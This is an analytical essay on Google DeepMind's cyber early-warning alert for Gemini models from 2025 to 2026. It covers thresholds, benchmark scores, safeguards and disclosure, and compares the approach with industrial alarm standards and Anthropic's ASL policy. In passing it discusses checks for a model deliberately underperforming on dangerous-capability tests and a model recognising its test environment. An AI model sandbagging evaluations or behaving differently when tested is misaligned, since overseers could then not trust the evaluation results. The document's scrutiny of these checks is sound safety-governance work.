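# What should happen when an AI early-warning indicator stays tripped for months

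## What an alert threshold is, and what can keep one tripped

Google's early warning about the cyberattack skills of its Gemini models first came on in spring 2025, when the company tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was still on in October 2026, when Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported that Google could no longer rule out that a model had reached the dangerous level that the warning is meant to precede. What should Google have done during that year and a half?

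Leading AI companies test their models for abilities that could do great damage if misused, such as helping someone break into computer networks or make biological weapons. They decide in advance what level of ability they regard as dangerous, and some add a lower level that leaves time to prepare. For cyberattacks, the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes an emerging consensus among the AI companies in this industry body on the core thresholds and how to test for them.

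An *early-warning indicator* is a measurement that people watch because it should change before a serious harm becomes possible. Google's cyber alert mainly used the number of hacking exercises that a model could solve. The *alert threshold* is the value of the indicator at which the organisation gets a warning and must look closer. The *action threshold* is the higher level that the alert warns of, at which the organisation must have strong safeguards in place.

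Google calls an action threshold a *critical capability level*, or CCL. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines CCLs as levels at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model is at the cyber CCL if, compared with a world without generative AI, it helps attackers with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale".

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google estimates how close it is to the CCL and draws up a response plan. When a model reaches the CCL, Google can release it publicly only if its governance body finds the remaining risk acceptable on the basis of a *safety case* (a written argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable in the stated use). In April 2026 Google added *tracked capability levels* for significant but less than severe harm in some domains. It added none for cyber, so the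 next fixed level after the cyber alert threshold is the CCL.

The distance between the alert threshold and the action threshold is the *safety buffer*. Google has described its size in two ways that are hard to reconcile. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) places alert thresholds "significantly below" the CCLs, while the glossary of the April 2026 framework places them "marginally earlier". The framework's list of changes for that version has no entry about this difference.

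The *test interval* is the time, or the amount of progress, between one full assessment and the next. A *standing alert* is one that is still on at two or more successive assessments.

### The promise behind an untripped alert

An alert threshold is useful because it lets a company draw conclusions about models it has not built yet. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that if a model stays below the threshold, Google can assume that no model developed before the next regular test will reach the CCL.

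Suppose a hypothetical scale measured cyber capability, with the alert at 60 and the CCL at 80, and models never gained more than 20 points between tests. If today's best model scores 59, no model the company builds before the next test can score above 79, so the company can skip the expensive assessment until then. If today's best model scores 65, it is still well below the CCL, but its successor could score 85, so the test result no longer rules out the next model reaching the CCL.

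All of this depends on what Google calls an approximate continuity assumption, which is that capability does not jump across the whole buffer from one test to the next. A jump that large would take a model past the buffer before the alert tripped, so Google also tests whenever it sees an exceptional jump.

The Gemini 2.5 Pro card has a small example of the promise lapsing. Google tested one version of the model in March 2025 and released an updated version in May. For biological and similar weapons, AI research skills and deceptive behaviour, it relied on the March results and published no new ones. For cyber, where the March version had tripped the alert, it had to repeat some of the tests.

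So once an alert trips, instead of relying on a forecast, Google has to show that each new model is below the CCL. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that if Google cannot rule out that a model has reached the CCL, it treats the model as if it had. The checks presumably get harder as models approach the CCL. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) still describes the buffer as the basis of Google's safety strategy, and the same passage reports that Google did extra cyber testing because earlier models had already reached the alert threshold.

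### Four things that can keep an alert on

The simplest explanation for a standing alert is that it is correct, and the hazard is between the two thresholds. If so, a second, unrelated measure should also put the model in that band, outside testers using their own tasks should agree, and scores should rise from model to model in steps that people can follow. Google had some evidence of this kind for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. External testers found the model faster than people at certain well-defined tasks and weaker on hard ones, and Google's cybersecurity team judged this consistent with its own results. This is weak support, because nearly any model does worse on hard tasks than on easy ones.

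An alert can also stay tripped because someone set it too low. In that case, models should pass it easily but still be far from the action threshold on tests that resemble the actual harm. Google DeepMind's response plan may include moving the alert threshold if the risk remains acceptable and capabilities "remain distant from a CCL". That is sensible engineering, but a company with a product to release would most like to believe that the alert was set too low. A year with the alert on and no terrible outcome doesn't support that explanation, because the same thing could happen if a real hazard were approaching slowly.

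Google's alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons shows how recalibration can clear an alert. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think tripped it in 2025, and for a while Google could not rule out that the model had reached the CCL, though later analysis did rule it out. Google then revised its framework to focus more directly on expected real-world harm and less on capability in isolation. Under the revised method, Google DeepMind found Gemini 3 Pro below the alert, even though it did significantly better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions and about as well on a test of troubleshooting in virology labs. The new method may well be better, since experts who tried to extract dangerous help from Gemini 3 Pro gained little over a web search, and most of that gain was saved time. A good way to check whether any such change has made an alert harder to trip is to run the older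 model through the new method and see if it still trips the alert.

An alert may also stay tripped because its test has stopped measuring the hazard. Google's older cyber benchmark had 12 hard challenges, each covering one bottleneck task, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability. The Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of them and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, which leaves almost no room to measure further improvement. Google had anticipated this and commissioned 13 harder challenges that simulate attacks from start to finish, none of which Gemini 3 Pro solved.

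That zero is the main reason Google gave for placing the model below the CCL. It is decent evidence that the model could not yet run such an attack unaided. But a zero is as uninformative as a nearly perfect score about how close the model is to the CCL, since a model that is one step short of finishing an attack scores the same as one that fails at the first step. With a nearly perfect score on one test and a zero on the other, Google could say that the model was somewhere in the band, but not much about where.

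Google gave the model between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if at least one succeeded, so a solved challenge doesn't show that the model can solve it reliably. The model found an unintended shortcut on two of the 11, and Google counted them anyway after its experts concluded that it could probably have solved them without it. Evaluators could check whether a test has worn out by seeing whether its scores still separate models that outside testers and working professionals can tell apart.

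The last possibility is that nobody has done anything that could clear the alert. To check this, one needs a record of what the organisation did after the alert came on, and then has to ask whether any of it could have moved the indicator. In Google's case, much of it could not. The safeguards in its framework include monitoring, account moderation and the patching of jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training). These make misuse harder, but the CCL is a level of capability without safeguards, and the hacking exercises measure what the model can do. The alert would stay on whether Google responded superbly or did nothing. In February 2026, Google DeepMind wrote that it continued to deploy mitigations in the cyber domain, much as it had written in November, and a reader could not tell from that sentence what had changed in between.

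These explanations can be true together. Google's cyber alert in late 2025 looks like a real hazard measured with a worn-out test.

### Alerts that clear by themselves, and alerts that mostly do not

How long an alert can reasonably stay on depends largely on whether the condition being monitored can subside. A patient with worrying vital signs often recovers, and a swarm of small earthquakes dies away. In both cases the alert clears without anyone changing the threshold, so watchful waiting is a legitimate response.

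AI capability mostly goes up. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reported that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024, and that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. Individual scores sometimes fall. Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than its predecessor on several tests of stealth and awareness of its own situation, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did considerably worse on cyber tasks in its slower Deep Think mode once Google accounted for the extra computation. But people can still use a stronger older model after a weaker one is released, so the hazard depends on the best model that attackers can get.

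If no one intervenes, a capability alert ends when the capability reaches the action threshold. It can end earlier if the developer moves the threshold, replaces the test or finds a way to remove the capability from the model.

Harm depends on defenders as well as attackers, and defenders use AI too. Google DeepMind cites automated cyber-defence and social adaptation as reasons not to require even stricter security for models at the cyber CCL. If defences improved faster than attackers' capability, an alert on expected harm could in principle clear while capability kept rising. Google's revised method moves somewhat towards assessing expected harm, though its published cyber results are still largely counts of solved challenges.

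### Stale alarms in industrial plants

Operators of refineries and chemical plants have long dealt with alarms that do not clear, and their industry has written rules for handling them. The two leading documents are ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, and EEMUA 191, a guide first published in 1999 by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association.

ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as a signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) concludes that if the operator does not need to respond, the plant should not have the alarm. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, adds that each alarm should have a defined response and come early enough for operators to carry it out before the situation gets worse. The alarm threshold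 therefore needs a safety buffer based on how long the response takes.

The industry then sorts alarms by age. According to Honeywell's *De-mystifying Alarm Management Standards*, EEMUA 191 defines a *standing* alarm as one that comes on and stays on for up to 24 hours. ISA-18.2 has no definition of a standing alarm, but in both documents an alarm that has been on for 24 hours or more is *stale*. The recommended ceilings are low:

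| Document | Kind of alarm | Recommended ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| ISA-18.2 | Stale | Fewer than 5 present on any day, with an action plan to address them |
| EEMUA 191, third edition (2013) | Standing | Fewer than 10, at a site with more than 1,000 configured alarms |
| EEMUA 191, third edition (2013) | Shelved, apart from maintenance | Fewer than 30, at a site of the same size |

Honeywell and Siemens both sell alarm software and have an interest in making the problem sound urgent, but they give the same ISA-18.2 ceiling. Siemens takes it from the 2009 edition, and Honeywell's paper is based on the 2016 edition. The EEMUA figures may have changed, because EEMUA released a fourth edition in late 2024, according to PWE's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024).

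In a control room, an alarm that has been on for a day goes on a list. The list must stay short, and somebody needs a plan for each alarm on it, even if no one has proved the alarm false. The same principle applies to AI alerts, in that an alert's age alone is enough to require action. However, a 24-hour limit makes no sense for a test that a laboratory runs a few times a year, and one AI alert does not crowd a control room the way dozens of old alarms do.

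Siemens lists three usual causes of alarms that last more than a day: the corrective action does not work, the equipment is broken or out of service, or the right alarm limit depends on what the plant is doing at the time. It also says that in many control rooms, more than half of the standing alarms come from pumps, fans and other motors that are not running.

Plants also have an accepted way to silence an alarm temporarily, called *shelving*. The operator removes the alarm from the active display, and it returns automatically after a preset time, so nobody has to remember it. The system must list every shelved alarm, and some systems let the operator record a reason. Changing an alarm's limit is a separate, stricter procedure, with review and authorisation beforehand and a log of the old value, the new value and who made the change. The time limit on shelving only helps if people don't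 keep renewing it. Honeywell describes operators who shelve or disable nuisance alarms for weeks or months with no plan to fix the cause.

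## Google's cyber alert from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon

Google's cyber alert, which refinery operators would have listed as stale after one day, stayed on for about 17 months and through at least seven models before Gemini 4 Argon.

The table draws on Google's model cards, which describe each new model, and on the longer safety reports that go with some of them. A skill challenge tests one task that an attacker must be able to do, and an end-to-end challenge simulates a whole attack. Google changed its tests over this period, so the scores do not form a single rising curve.

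| Date of card | Model | Published cyber score | What Google said of the alert | What Google did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 of 12 hard skill challenges | Reached; a model might reach the CCL within months | Started a response plan: more frequent tests, faster work on safeguards |
| 1 August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 4 of 12 hard skill challenges | Still reached | Deployed safeguards, kept testing more often |
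| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 11 of 12 hard skill challenges; 0 of 13 end-to-end challenges | Still reached, under a revised framework | Continued to deploy safeguards |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | None in the card | Still reached, with higher capability | Ran extra cyber tests, continued to deploy safeguards |
| 19 May 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | None in the card | Earlier models had reached it; this one is below the CCL | Relied on the 3.1 Pro assessment, plus extra cyber tests |
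| 21 July 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | None in the card | Same as for 3.5 Flash | Same as for 3.5 Flash, plus stronger safeguards against jailbreaks |
| 13 August 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | None in the card | Still reached | Assessed the model in every domain, updated its cyber safeguards |
| 13 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 12 of 12 end-to-end scenarios, against 5 for the previous generation | Could not rule out the CCL | Wrote a safety case, gave vetted defenders early access, then released the model to everyone |

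### What the hacking test measures

Google wants to know how much a model would cut an attacker's costs. For its work on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind took more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years and split each into seven phases. It then asked one or two experts per case what each phase had cost and how much of that phase AI could automate.

Google DeepMind (2025) described its approach to the test in April 2025. It had adapted established security frameworks such as MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, to cover an attack from the first scouting of the target to the final damage. Google then picked four "key skills" that attackers need, which are reconnaissance, developing tools, using tools and staying hidden. An outside company supplied 50 challenges in those skills. In a typical one, the model must break into a simulated system and find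 a hidden piece of data. Google rates the easy challenges at the level of a college student, the medium ones at that of a graduate student and the 12 hard ones at that of an experienced security professional.

Google counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once, and the number of attempts has varied from 10 for some older models to 200 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 100 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 75 for Gemini 3 Pro. If attempts are independent, a model with probability *p* of solving a challenge on each attempt has probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* of solving it at least once in *N* attempts. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts would get credit for the challenge about 10% of the time with 10 attempts, 53% with 75 and 87% with 200.

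Google gave newer models more attempts so that the test would catch rare successes, and a safety test is right to err toward counting them. An attacker who has a copy of the target's software can fail in private as often as they like. On a live network, though, each failure may alert the defenders, so a model that succeeds once in 75 attempts is much less useful there than the score suggests.

Google's cybersecurity experts then review the results and judge whether the model has reached the CCL. Under Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework, the alert threshold can draw on test results, expert assessments and "other sources of information", so it need not be a plain number.

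### Spring and summer 2025: the response plan

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. In April, Fortune (2025) reported that this appeared to break the company's promises, including one made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, to disclose its models' capabilities and the results of its risk assessments. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that the documents were coming. In the first model card, dated 16 April, Google DeepMind still described the report on dangerous capabilities as "coming soon". The card included the results by 9 May. People had been using the model for at least three weeks, and perhaps six, before Google told them that the model had tripped an alert.

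On the key skills test, Google DeepMind reported that the March version solved 6 of 8 easy challenges, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones. The May version solved 5, 13 and 4. Google placed both versions below the CCL but thought revisions "in the next few months" might reach it.

At the time, a model would reach the CCL if it cut the overall cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more, compared with their cost using the AI of 2024. A second cyber CCL covered models that could drastically cut the cost of complete attacks on poorly defended organisations. Google found that 2.5 Pro had reached neither CCL.

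Google said publicly that its response plan included testing models more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. In August, it reported in its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) that it had deployed safeguards and was still testing more often. Deep Think, a version of the model that explores several ideas in parallel, again solved 4 of the 12 hard challenges, though it solved 17 of the 28 medium ones. In later cards, Google mentions extra tests on particular models but no longer mentions more frequent testing.

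So far this looks like a reasonable response to an early warning. Google had said what it would do, and three months later said it had done it. Outsiders still could not tell what frequency Google meant by "more often", or what the safeguards had achieved.

### November 2025: a harder test and a new definition

Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, compared with 6 for "Gemini 2.5 models". Its cards for 2.5 Pro and Deep Think both give 4 of 12, and it did not explain the difference. It may have run the old models again with more attempts, or the 6 may belong to another member of the family, such as 2.5 Flash, which had 200 attempts. The increase to 11 is five or seven challenges, depending on which earlier figure is used.

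Extra attempts cannot explain the jump, because Gemini 3 Pro had fewer per challenge (75) than 2.5 Pro (100). But Google also gave the new model more steps per attempt and tools for searching the web and reading long files, and it warned that the scores were not strictly comparable. It preferred to measure the newest model as well as it could, even if that made comparison with older ones less reliable. That is the right choice for deciding whether to release Gemini 3 Pro, but a bad one for learning how fast the hazard is growing. Running 2.5 Pro again with the new tools would have helped with both.

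The bigger problem is that Google changed its mind about what the hard challenges showed. In May it had called them representative of real-world scenarios, and it placed 2.5 Pro below the CCL mainly because that model failed most of them. Six months later Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all of them, and Google placed it below the CCL because it solved none of the 13 new end-to-end challenges. This can easily look like changing the test after a model did well on it.

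A decent answer is that a test can be good at ruling a capability out and poor at ruling it in. A model that cannot do the separate tasks will not manage a whole attack, but one that can do each of them may still fail when it has to find a weakness, use it, map the network from inside and then break into a second machine. Google had also ordered the harder set of tests in advance.

Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* quoted Slater, whose company sells automated security testing, as saying that public cyber benchmarks were "totally saturated" by the end of 2025. Slater wanted tests of longer attacks in realistic environments, with a measure of the effort each attack takes. Google's new challenges came closer to this, but Google published only the number of successes.

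Google's answer would have been more convincing if the company had said in May which result, on which test, would mean that a model had reached the CCL. Because it had not, critics could not tell whether Google had planned to change the test or did so because it was convenient.

The definition of the CCL changed during the same months. Version 3.0 of the framework, from September 2025, replaced the factor of ten with the present test of added expected harm "at severe scale". There is a good argument for the new wording, because an attack that becomes ten times cheaper does little damage if defenders routinely block it. But the framework puts no figure on "severe scale", so outsiders will find it much harder to argue about than whether a cost has fallen tenfold. Google also stopped reporting on its second cyber CCL and dropped the older hacking tests that went with it, saying they added little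 to the key skills test.

Between August and November, Google changed the model, the main test and the definition of the dangerous level. It published no scores for the 2.5 models on the 13 new challenges. Such scores would have shown at least whether the new challenges could distinguish one generation of models from the next.

The zero would mean little if Gemini 3 Pro had deliberately underperformed. Google ran automated checks for this in every domain and found no cases, although in some other tests the model's written reasoning showed that it recognised that the environment was artificial.

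The November report also has a fuller account of the safeguards than the earlier cards. Google trained the model to refuse some requests and put filters around it. The model would still explain known vulnerabilities, discuss defensive coding and answer general questions about attacks if the answers were easy to find online, but it was meant to refuse concrete help with an attack. Google judged that the safeguards "substantially reduce the risk posed". Google had people inside and outside the company try to break them, but the report has no figure for how often they succeeded.

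### February to August 2026: cards without scores

Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had greater cyber capability than Gemini 3 Pro but gave no number. The model had reached the alert threshold but not the CCL. It would have been useful to know whether 3.1 Pro had solved any of the 13 end-to-end challenges, because Google had placed Gemini 3 Pro below the CCL on the grounds that it solved none of them.

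The next two releases were Flash models, Google's line of faster and cheaper models. In both the *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), Google DeepMind relied on its assessment of 3.1 Pro. It argued that the Flash models were unlikely to reach any CCL because 3.1 Pro was its most generally capable model and the Flash models were not materially more capable than it in the areas the framework covers.

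That is a sensible way to save effort when the new model is weaker. But in Google's own benchmark table, 3.6 Flash scored 49% on a test of long software engineering tasks, compared with 12% for 3.1 Pro, and 63.9% on a test of machine learning engineering, compared with 42.6%. A model may improve a lot at software engineering and little at hacking. Still, an end-to-end attack requires carrying out a long series of technical steps without losing track, and Gemini 3 Pro had failed at that.

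Google relied on the old assessment in every domain except cyber. Because earlier models had tripped the cyber alert, it ran additional cyber tests on both Flash models and found them below the CCL. These tests were probably the most useful result of the standing alert in 2026. No alert was on in the other domains, and Google published no new results in them for either model.

It is less clear what those additional tests consisted of. In July, a reader looking for figures would have gone from the 3.6 Flash card to the 3.1 Pro card, as Google suggests, and then to the Gemini 3 Pro report, which gives scores for a model that was by then eight months old.

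Google made its safeguards more resistant to jailbreaks for 3.6 Flash and updated them again for 3.7 Flash. Both changes applied to cyber as well as to biological and similar weapons. So the statement "we continue to deploy mitigations", which recurs in some form in the model cards, referred to real changes.

In August, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) again reported results in every domain, and the company published a separate safety report alongside it. The card's two-sentence entry on cyber stated that the model had reached the alert threshold but not the CCL, and that Google continued to deploy mitigations.

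### October 2026: Argon

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that Argon solved all 12 end-to-end attack scenarios, while the previous generation solved 5. Google concluded that it could not rule out that Argon had reached the cyber Critical Capability Level (CCL), and so had to treat it as having done so.

Gemini 3 Pro's zero can't safely be compared with the 5 and the 12 in the Argon report, because Gemini 3 Pro faced 13 challenges and Argon faced 12 scenarios. The sets differ by at least one item and possibly by all of them. The rise from 5 to 12 is a safe comparison because both scores come from the same scenarios. Argon's full score doesn't show how much harder an attack it could manage, and the old test had the same problem with Gemini 3 Pro.

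The 5 means that Google already had models before Argon that could complete some simulated attacks from start to finish. An early warning should produce this kind of information, but none of the cards from February to August includes it.

A large jump was perhaps to be expected. Argon was Google's first proprietary model above the Flash class in more than seven months, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently. On the company's index of general capability, Argon scored 53, Gemini 3.8 Flash 41 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 30. About half of Argon's improvement over 3.1 Pro had therefore already appeared in 3.8 Flash, at least on general tasks.

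Google's response to Argon was more specific than its earlier responses. It supported the release with a safety case, and its report has separate sections on how much cyber misuse the safeguards cover and how well they withstand jailbreaks. Google also staggered the release. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), the company's announcement on 30 September, described the model as "rolling out soon". *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that a select group of trusted cyber defenders would get it first, through Google's Fairwind Program. Their version had no cyber safeguards, since a model that refuses to write exploits is little help in checking whether a flaw is dangerous. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) explained that developers, businesses and consumers would have to wait.

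They waited 13 days, until Kavukcuoglu announced general access on 13 October. According to Newsroom America's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026), Google was adding hundreds of partners to the Fairwind Program at the same time.

Giving defenders a head start is a good idea, and this one produced a result. Google said that Argon had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide. But 13 days is a short time to find flaws, write patches and get hospitals to install them. The head start matters most if the safeguards on the public version fail, because attackers can then get the full capability, and those 13 days will have been most of the protection that defenders had.

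Google could have started such a programme while the alert was on. A model that has reached the alert threshold but not the CCL is already useful to defenders, and the purpose of an early warning is to get this sort of work done before models reach the dangerous level. Google may have done some of this privately, but its model cards from that period do not mention it.

### The biology alert that cleared and came back

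When Deep Think tripped the alert for biological and similar weapons in August 2025, Google acted before it knew whether the model had reached the CCL. The model's card lists blocks on dangerous answers, several tiers of monitoring, action against abusive accounts, and attempts by testers to get around these safeguards. Google had also already written an internal safety case. The card has one sentence about safeguards and testing for cyber, where the alert had by then been on for months.

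Part of the difference is fair, because a model that might be at the critical capability level (CCL) calls for a stronger response than one that is only at the alert threshold. But Google's handling of the former shows that it could produce a list of measures and a safety case before it had determined whether the model was at the CCL, and could tell the public about them.

The alert cleared in November, when Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro under the revised framework. The revision widened the CCL, which had covered helping people with few resources to cause mass casualties, to include people with moderate resources. But the new CCL also requires additional expected harm, which is harder to show than good answers to laboratory questions.

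The alert was still off for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, but it came back in August with Gemini 3.7 Flash. In its tests of that model, Google DeepMind found that some experts could get accurate and usable information for every step of both attack scenarios they tried. It placed the model above the alert threshold but below the CCL, because average results were modest and experts had to steer the model to some of the details. Two months later, Google could not rule out that Argon had reached the CCL.

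The biology alert gave 14 months' warning counting from Deep Think, but only two counting from 3.7 Flash. This does not prove that the all-clear for Gemini 3 Pro was a mistake, since 3.7 Flash and Argon are different models and Google never found that Gemini 3 Pro was close to the CCL. Google also kept its biological safeguards running while the alert was off.

With the biology alert off, Google had no special reason to run extra biology tests on 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash, and it inferred their safety from 3.1 Pro. It built 3.6 Flash on 3.5 Flash, and 3.7 Flash on 3.6 Flash. Either 3.5 Flash or 3.6 Flash may already have been at the alert threshold in May or July, and nobody outside Google could know. The cyber alert stayed on, and Google ran new cyber tests each time.

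### What Google's framework asks of an alert that stays on

Google DeepMind's framework defines a response plan as a plan the company puts in place when a model reaches a "new alert threshold". It does not clearly require a new plan, or a review of the old one, when later models trip the same alert. Google has to look at how close each assessed model is to the CCL, and it reviews the whole framework at least once a year, but the requirements don't get stricter the longer an alert stays on.

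The alert also does not affect whether Google may release a model. Under the April 2026 version, a model that has reached no tracked or critical level automatically counts as an acceptable risk for further development and deployment, even if it has tripped the alert. Google deserves credit for deploying cyber safeguards throughout the period anyway, but no release depended on a finding that they worked.

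A tracked capability level for cyber would have changed this. When a model reaches a tracked level, Google must test the model's safeguards, assess the remaining risk and have its governance body accept that risk before releasing the model to the public. These requirements roughly suit a model that is well past the alert but not yet at the CCL. In April 2026 Google created one tracked level for biological and similar weapons and another for stealth and situational awareness (a model's ability to evade oversight and to work out its own circumstances). It created none for cyber, the one domain with an active alert at the time, and said only that it might add more levels as its threat modelling develops.

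One possible reason not to set a lower cyber level is that Google's models might have passed it on the day it was created. Criminals already do significant damage with ordinary hacking tools, and models from several companies can help them. A lower level could therefore have become another indicator that is always tripped. But a tracked level comes with duties, and it would have been good for those duties to apply from the first day.

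The three kinds of threshold also have no clear order. In August, Google found that 3.7 Flash had reached the alert for the biology CCL but not the tracked level, which is supposed to capture risks at a lower capability than the CCL. If all three lie on one scale, the alert must be lower than the tracked level, so it can hardly be just below the CCL, where the framework's glossary puts it. More likely, they measure somewhat different things, because the tracked level and the CCL concern different amounts of harm. People who hear that a model is "below the tracked level" may assume that no alert is on, which would be wrong for 3.7 Flash.

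Google may also move an alert threshold. If progress is so fast that the safety buffer is no longer adequate, Google may adjust the threshold, which in practice would mean lowering it. A response plan may also update the threshold while the CCL is still distant, which would normally mean raising it.

Raising an alert threshold can be right. The first estimate of where to set it is bound to be rough, and an alert that trips far too early wastes people's attention. The Frontier Model Forum points out that cyber thresholds are inherently difficult to set because new vulnerabilities keep appearing, old ones get patched, and what counts as an advanced capability today may be routine defensive practice later.

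The clause's weakness is that Google itself judges whether the risk is acceptable and whether the CCL is distant. The clause does not require Google to announce the change, publish the old and new values or get an outsider to agree. Plants with the strictest alarm rules at least log such changes. The clause also sets no time limit, so a company could leave an alert on for a year without deciding whether its threshold was correct or too low, which is arguably worse than raising the threshold openly.

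Google has not said that it used this clause for the cyber alert. Using it would have been hard to justify by November 2025, with 11 of 12 hard challenges solved. The best time to consider it was probably August, when Deep Think solved 4 of 12, the same as its predecessor, and several months of testing had produced no sign of the CCL.

### What remains unpublished, and how much it matters

Google's cards and framework do not give the value of the cyber alert threshold. Readers can infer only that Gemini 2.0 fell short of it and that 2.5 Pro reached it, based on solving 4 of 12 hard challenges and whatever else the experts considered. The threshold may also have changed since then, because in November Google wrote that Gemini 3 Pro met "an early warning alert threshold" under the updated framework.

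Google's documents give no deadlines either. The response plan had no published date by which safeguards had to meet a given standard, and no date on which Google would decide whether the alert still made sense. The documents also name nobody responsible for the alert, and they became vaguer on this point over time. The 2025 cards for 2.5 Pro and Deep Think name Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council as the body that made release decisions. The Gemini 3 Pro report refers only to "Google's internal decision making processes", and the 2026 framework refers to "the appropriate governance function".

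Google may well have all of this internally. Its framework describes clearly allocated responsibilities and escalation procedures. There are good reasons to keep some details private, because a precise account of which attacks a model can almost complete would interest attackers. But publishing a deadline or a job title would not help them carry out an attack.

The case for Google's conduct is stronger than this list of gaps may suggest. Google told the public that the alert had tripped, when it could have said only that 2.5 Pro was "below the CCL". It ordered a harder test before the old one stopped being useful. It had cyber safeguards in use 14 months before it had a model that might need them. When it released that model, it said the same day that it could not rule out that the model had reached the CCL, though this was awkward to admit about a new product.

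Holding back the earlier models would also have kept them from defenders. The effect on attackers depends on what other models they can get, which Google's framework allows it to consider. If other public models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards, releasing one more adds little risk. This argument is plausible, since Artificial Analysis found Argon level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on general capability. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

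The most convincing criticism is that Google disclosed less about the alert as the alert became more important. Google reported detailed scores when its models solved 4 of 12 skill challenges. It then stopped publishing scores in its model cards, and at some point in the months that followed, its models learned to complete whole attacks. Publishing a single count with each card would have let outsiders anticipate this without giving attackers anything they could use.

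After Google published the first Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, Fortune reported an AI governance expert's similar concern that Google might stop publishing separate results for versions of a model tailored to a purpose such as coding or cybersecurity, even though these can behave quite differently from the original. Google unveiled a cybersecurity version, Gemini 4 Carbon, on 28 October 2026. The Culled Criterion's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber Defense* (2026), from a news site that uses AI in its writing, describes it as a model for finding, confirming and fixing security flaws, available only to trusted defenders. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list with entries up to 5 November, has no card for it.

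## How Anthropic and OpenAI handle a threshold they cannot rule out

Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly avoided alerts like Google's by skipping the waiting stage. When they are unsure whether a model has reached a dangerous level, they apply that level's safeguards at once and keep testing. Google does the same once it cannot rule out that a model has reached a CCL, as it did with Argon. Anthropic's rules in May 2025 required it to act earlier, by applying the next level of safeguards to any model it had not yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" a threshold.

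On the hypothetical scale with an alert at 60 and the CCL at 80, a Google model that scores 65 gets a closer look and a response plan. Under Anthropic's rule, the same model gets the safeguards meant for 80, so nobody has to decide what to do if a model stays in the safety buffer for a year.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic calls its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Until May 2025 it released every model under ASL-2, which meant training models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and guarding their weights against opportunistic theft. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief could run them without any safeguards. ASL-3 is meant to hold off sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic required it for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use weapons such as biological ones.

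According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need ASL-3 protections, but the company began preparing them because it thought models in the near future might. When Claude Opus 4 was ready three months later, Anthropic had not determined whether it had crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models, so it released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, stayed at ASL-2.

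Anthropic argued that turning on safeguards early makes releases simpler and lets the company improve the safeguards in real use before it is certain they are needed. This seems right, because finding out whether a model could help a beginner make a weapon is slow, and a company with a release date has good reason to want a reassuring answer. If the safeguards are already on, much less depends on that answer.

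But the company then has less reason to find out whether the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that it would keep evaluating Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the protections if the model was below the threshold. By July 2026, this provisional measure had become permanent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company plans to "maintain or improve on" ASL-3 protections for this hazard.

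In this case permanence looks justified. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a critic in October 2026 that the company had seen concerning results in trials of how much its models help with biology, and that it had blocked possible attempts to misuse them for bioweapons (reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Anthropic also does not apply ASL-3 to every model. It released the small Claude Haiku 4.5 under ASL-2 in October 2025, after tests suggested limited risk.

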